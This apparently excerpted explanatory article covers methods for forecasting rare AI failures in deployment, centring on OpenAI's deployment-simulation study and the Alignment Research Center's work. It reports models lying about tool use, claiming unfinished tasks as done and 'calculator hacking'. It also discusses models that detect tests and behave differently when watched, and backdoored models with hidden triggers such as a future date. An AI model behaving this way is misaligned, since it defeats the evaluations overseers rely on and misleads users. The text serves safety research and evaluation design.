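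Finished weights may also not contain the necessary explanation in a usable form. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals anything beyond what it outputs for each input. If someone had scrambled a network this way, studying its weights would be no better than sampling. The Alignment Research Center therefore wants to watch the network during training and record new structure as it forms, using about as much compute as the training itself. An outside tester who has only the finished weights could not use this method.

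In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the organization about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems can take over the work. He points out that anyone can give GPT-5.6 random maths problems and measure how often it solves them, but nobody can predict that rate by analyzing how the model works. He thinks an explanation very likely exists, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding one is about as easy as training the model.

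Other researchers are using activations for more immediate purposes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to fully understand how networks work to research that could help with safety within 18 months. One priority is monitoring a model's activations for signs of misaligned reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Such a monitor could catch a failure as it happens, but developers could not use it to estimate in advance how often failures will occur.

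## When the prompts come from real use

Wu and Hilton drew their prompts from formulas, so they could calculate D(x) for any prompt and generate billions more. The deployment distribution, the distribution of prompts in real use, has no formula. A developer can sample logged prompts at random, which is enough for direct sampling, the Gumbel-tail forecast and QLD. But nobody can calculate the probability that a user will type a given new prompt. Importance sampling needs that probability for its weights, D(x)/q(x), and the Metropolis–Hastings search needs it to compare a prompt before and after an edit.

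A developer could train a second language model on the logs and use it as D. But the estimate would then describe the texts this second model generates, which probably differ most from real traffic in the unusual prompts that cause rare failures.

Real traffic is also largely private, and it changes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages per day than at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task. More than half of active users now mainly write in a language other than English. Last year's prompts therefore come from a slightly different D than today's.

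### From a tiny probability to failures per day

United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts the traffic in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day, from over 700 million weekly users. The volume is probably higher now, since BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports a larger user base. Multiplying the older figure by μ gives the expected number of failures:

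| μ per message | Failures per day | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,500 | 910,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 | 910 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0025 | 0.9 |

Here the prompt x is the whole conversation up to and including the user's latest message. The expected numbers are correct even if messages in one conversation are related, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values whether or not the draws are independent.

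Whether a rare behaviour will appear in real use depends on how rare it is. Angell and colleagues write that even rare worst-case behaviours will occur when people query models billions of times a day. But at 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ per message would take about 1,100 years to appear on average. A developer who can only say that μ is "very small" can't tell whether the behaviour is likely to appear in use.

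### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI samples from real traffic before a release by a method it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which Marcus Williams and colleagues at the company published in June 2026, describes five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
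2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Write a grader prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and freeze it. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

In the notation used so far, this is direct sampling with the previous model's traffic as D, the new model as M and a grader as C. The comparison in step 5 tests how well the method predicts the grader's output on real traffic. It doesn't test whether the grader is right, because the same grading mistakes would appear on both sides of the comparison.

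Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and about 200,000 each were with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from developers' own applications and conversations with attached files. So even the developer's D covers only part of the deployment distribution.

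The graders, copies of GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate or extremism. The other nine include inventing the results of a tool, claiming to have finished an unfinished task, and "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.

The method regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't capture how a user would respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

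### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predicted and actual rates for 20 categories in each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Across these 60 pairs, the correlation on a logarithmic scale is 0.91. The median error is a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

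These numbers are less impressive than they look. The most common category for GPT-5.4 was almost 150 times as frequent as the rarest, so a forecaster who only knows which categories are common will get a high correlation. The simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the published rates for GPT-5.4, and copying GPT-5.2's rates gives about 0.87. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both. The worst error is a factor of 21 for the simulation and about 5 for copying.

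The simulation is more useful when behaviour changes between models. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

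The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost perfectly, and copying would have missed it. It also predicted a large fall in calculator hacking, to 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate tripled to 35.2. Chance can't explain that error, because 200,000 replies at the true rate would contain about 70 cases. Overall, the simulation was closer than copying in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

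Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of them, and the tests did so in 7. Three of the tests' six misses were ties on extremism, because the tests produced no extremism failures in any model.

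OpenAI's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, but the team registered only the first set before the release, on 6 March 2026. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, so the paper calls the forecasts "outcome-blinded". After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two errors in the baselines, both of which had favoured the simulation. In the corrected analysis, the simulation doesn't beat copying (p = 0.66) and narrowly beats the tests (p = 0.047), a result that the paper says shouldn't count as confirmatory. The March forecasts didn't significantly beat either baseline.

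The June and July versions of the paper agree on all of this and contain the same figures. The July version mostly corrects the wording. The announcement is a little vaguer about the worst errors. It says they can be roughly ten times larger than the median, which would be a factor of about 15, while the paper gives a factor of 21.

### Changed prompts and an imperfect test environment

A forecast can fail because users of the new model send different prompts, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on openings from its own real conversations. Call the rate from this run B, the original forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations A, and the actual rate R. Then

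A/R = (A/B) · (B/R)

A and B come from the same model in the same test environment, so A/B measures the effect of the changed prompts. B and R come from the same model and the same traffic, so B/R measures the effect of the environment. The two ratios can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and they have since fixed it.

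This is good news for the method, since a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict its users. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products released within a few months of each other, and the researchers warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Rates for the same model also varied from week to week, often by more than they differed between successive models. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. If the rest comes from changes in user prompts, the most recent conversations should give the best forecasts.

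Agents make the environment much harder to reproduce. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

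They then showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. At first, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the tool simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and a read-only network connection. Rates of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's simulated sessions were also similar to those in real ones. That test used openings from GPT-5.4's own sessions, so it tested the simulated environment but not whether a new model would change what employees ask for.

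### The rarest behaviour a simulation can detect

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Roughly 200,000 conversations were sampled from each of the older models, so a behaviour that rare would appear about once in each sample. At 2.5 billion messages a day, it would appear 12,500 times a day.

Williams and colleagues also set a higher threshold of 0.003%, predicting before GPT-5.4's release that it would show no new kind of misbehaviour more often than this in real use. Their audit of about 700,000 conversations afterwards found none. For a single behaviour that never appeared in the audit, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3/700,000, or about 0.0004%, far below the threshold.

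The 0.003% comes from a different calculation. The researchers assumed that their audit would catch any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times but might miss a rarer one. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. The chance of seeing a behaviour fewer than ten times falls to 0.5% when its expected count is 20. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives 0.00286%, or one message in 35,000.

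The calculation is sound, but it relies on the audit catching everything that appears ten times. The evidence for this is one retrospective test, in which the researchers simulated the release of GPT-5.1 and the audit found calculator hacking, which was new in that model and fairly common.

For a catastrophic failure, both thresholds are far too high. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would probably miss. The chance of seeing it at least once is

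1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − exp(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

If it did appear once, the estimated rate would be one in a million, ten times too high.

They suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for this, as in importance sampling. This doesn't require a formula for D(x), as long as the developer reuses logged prompts and knows how common each type of conversation is. If all the failures in the example occur in one type of conversation that makes up 0.1% of traffic, the failure rate within that type is one in 10,000. A million of these conversations would then contain about 100 failures. Multiplying the measured rate by 0.1% gives an estimate of the overall rate, with a relative standard error of about 10%.

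To collect a million such conversations, the developer would have to sort through about a billion. A large developer may have that many. The saving still depends on correctly guessing which type of conversation contains the failures. If half the failures occurred in other types, the sample would contain only about 50 failures, and the estimate would be half the true rate, with a reported error of only about 14%.

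### Stand-ins for real traffic

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations that Schwarzer and Niekum used to test the Gumbel-tail forecast. The people who wrote them got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting the collectors publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

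Forecasts from WildChat prompts, which were two or three years old, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. That is a surprisingly small loss of accuracy for prompts that old. The WildChat forecasts were worse at ranking models. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in a category only 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

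Outsiders also can't see the models' full reasoning, which the graders use to detect behaviours such as deliberate fabrication. Without it, the average error in those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. All these results are for OpenAI's models, and WildChat may represent the users of other companies' models less well. WildChat also contains ordinary chats, so it is no substitute for coding-agent sessions.

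Tests built from difficult prompts are a much poorer guide to frequency. These are failure rates for GPT-5.4 on the Challenging Prompts and in real traffic:

| Category | Challenging Prompts | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% |

Both columns are correct values of μ for the same model, but under different distributions, and no single factor converts one to the other. Violence is over 1,000 times as common in the tests as in real traffic, while sexual content is about 60 times as common. Violence is therefore the more common failure in the tests, even though sexual content is more common in real traffic.

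Estimates from synthetic prompts show the same dependence. In RARETRAP, they varied greatly with the small model used to build the prompts. Eshra and colleagues point out that changing the small model changes the quantity being measured. Each estimate may be accurate for its own prompts, but a model's "failure rate" is undefined until someone specifies the prompts.

A model can also behave differently on artificial prompts because it detects a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from a test or from real use. In each group of traditional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If a model misbehaves only when it doesn't detect a test, recognizable tests could produce an estimate of zero, however many prompts they include.

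### Prompts chosen by an adversary

Some changes in traffic have a limited effect on μ. Let D′ be the new distribution and μ′ the new target probability. If no prompt becomes more than c times as likely as before, then, with h(x) = 1 for prompts that cause the behaviour and 0 for the rest,

μ′ = Σ_x D′(x) · h(x) ≤ c · Σ_x D(x) · h(x) = c · μ

For example, OpenAI lists Burmese among the languages whose share of users has grown fastest. Suppose a model fails once in a million prompts in Burmese and once in 100 million in other languages. If Burmese grows from 0.1% to 0.5% of traffic, c is 5, so μ can't rise more than fivefold. In this case μ rises by about 36%, from 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

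No such limit applies to someone who chooses prompts in order to cause a failure. An attack prompt may contain a string of characters that no ordinary user would ever type, so D(x) is practically zero and c is astronomically large. If attackers send a share a of all prompts and succeed with probability s, the new rate is

μ′ = (1 − a) · μ + a · s

If μ is 10⁻⁹ for ordinary users and one prompt in a million comes from an attacker who succeeds 10% of the time, then μ′ is about 10⁻⁷, and the expected number of failures in 2.5 billion messages rises from 2.5 to about 250. Attackers cause nearly all of these failures, so making the model ten times safer for ordinary users would prevent about two, while halving the attackers' success rate would prevent about 125.

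A developer can include attacks in the estimate by treating the attack method as a distribution over prompts, as the Alignment Research Center suggests for red teams. A red team's procedure turns random choices into prompts, so one can ask how likely it is to produce a prompt that causes a catastrophe, even if it has never produced one. If that probability is one in a million per attempt, a team that makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly find no failures, but attackers who make 10 million attempts with the same procedure would succeed about ten times.

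Attackers may not use the red team's procedure, though. They may search harder, and they learn from failed attempts. Once someone publishes a working prompt, others can copy it, and its probability under D′ can rise overnight from almost zero to one in a million.

A shift in prompts can also be dangerous if the model responds to a feature that appears only in future prompts. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Replaying conversations from 2026 would give an estimate of zero for the probability of abnormal behavior. The developer could change the dates in the old prompts, but would think to do so only if they suspected that dates mattered.

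### A distribution wide enough for every prompt

To deal with unknown shifts, a developer could use a very broad distribution D that gives some probability to every prompt the model could meet, as Wu and Hilton suggest for detecting deceptive alignment.

The Alignment Research Center describes a few ways to build such a distribution. One is to add noise to known prompts. Suppose each token in a past prompt has a 1% chance of being replaced by a random token from a vocabulary of 48,262. Most of the prompt stays realistic, but if it originally contained none of the tokens in a three-token trigger, the noise produces the trigger in a given position only about once in 10²⁰ prompts. Enough noise makes the distribution uniform, so that every possible prompt is equally likely. The trigger then appears in that position about once in 10¹⁴ prompts, but nearly all the prompts are gibberish. The center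 also suggests using other AI systems to modify old prompts or write new ones, which should give realistic dangerous prompts a higher probability.

A wide distribution can guarantee little about real use. By the inequality for μ′, the future failure rate is at most c times μ if the distribution gives every prompt at least 1/c of its probability in future traffic. Under a uniform distribution over 26-token prompts, each prompt has a probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹²², but a single dangerous prompt could later make up one in a thousand messages. To guarantee a future rate below one in a billion, the developer would have to show that μ is smaller than the probability of one prompt, which means showing that no dangerous prompt exists.

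The Alignment Research Center would use the estimates differently, to tell a deceptive model from a harmless one. It argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a model to take by accident, so a model that sometimes chooses them deliberately should have a far higher μ than one that never does. If the values were 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁰, even an estimate off by a factor of a million would separate them. Direct sampling is useless at either value, and a search is unlikely to find the trigger, so the estimate would probably have to come from the model's internals.

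False alarms could ruin this comparison. Even if the check for catastrophes wrongly flagged only one harmless output in a trillion, false alarms would outnumber real catastrophes by 100 million to one on a wide distribution where the real trigger appears once in 10²⁰ prompts. The deceptive and harmless models would then look the same. The very strict definition of catastrophe that Wu and Hilton call for would reduce false alarms, but a stricter definition may also leave out more real catastrophes.

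A wide distribution may also give too little weight to a prompt that only the model predicts. The Alignment Research Center's example is a model that acts only when its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, which it predicts someone will eventually solve. The developer can't write that prompt today, because nobody knows the solution, and random text would practically never contain it. The center hopes to handle such cases by finding out what the model predicts about its future inputs and using those predictions in the estimate, but it doesn't yet have a method.
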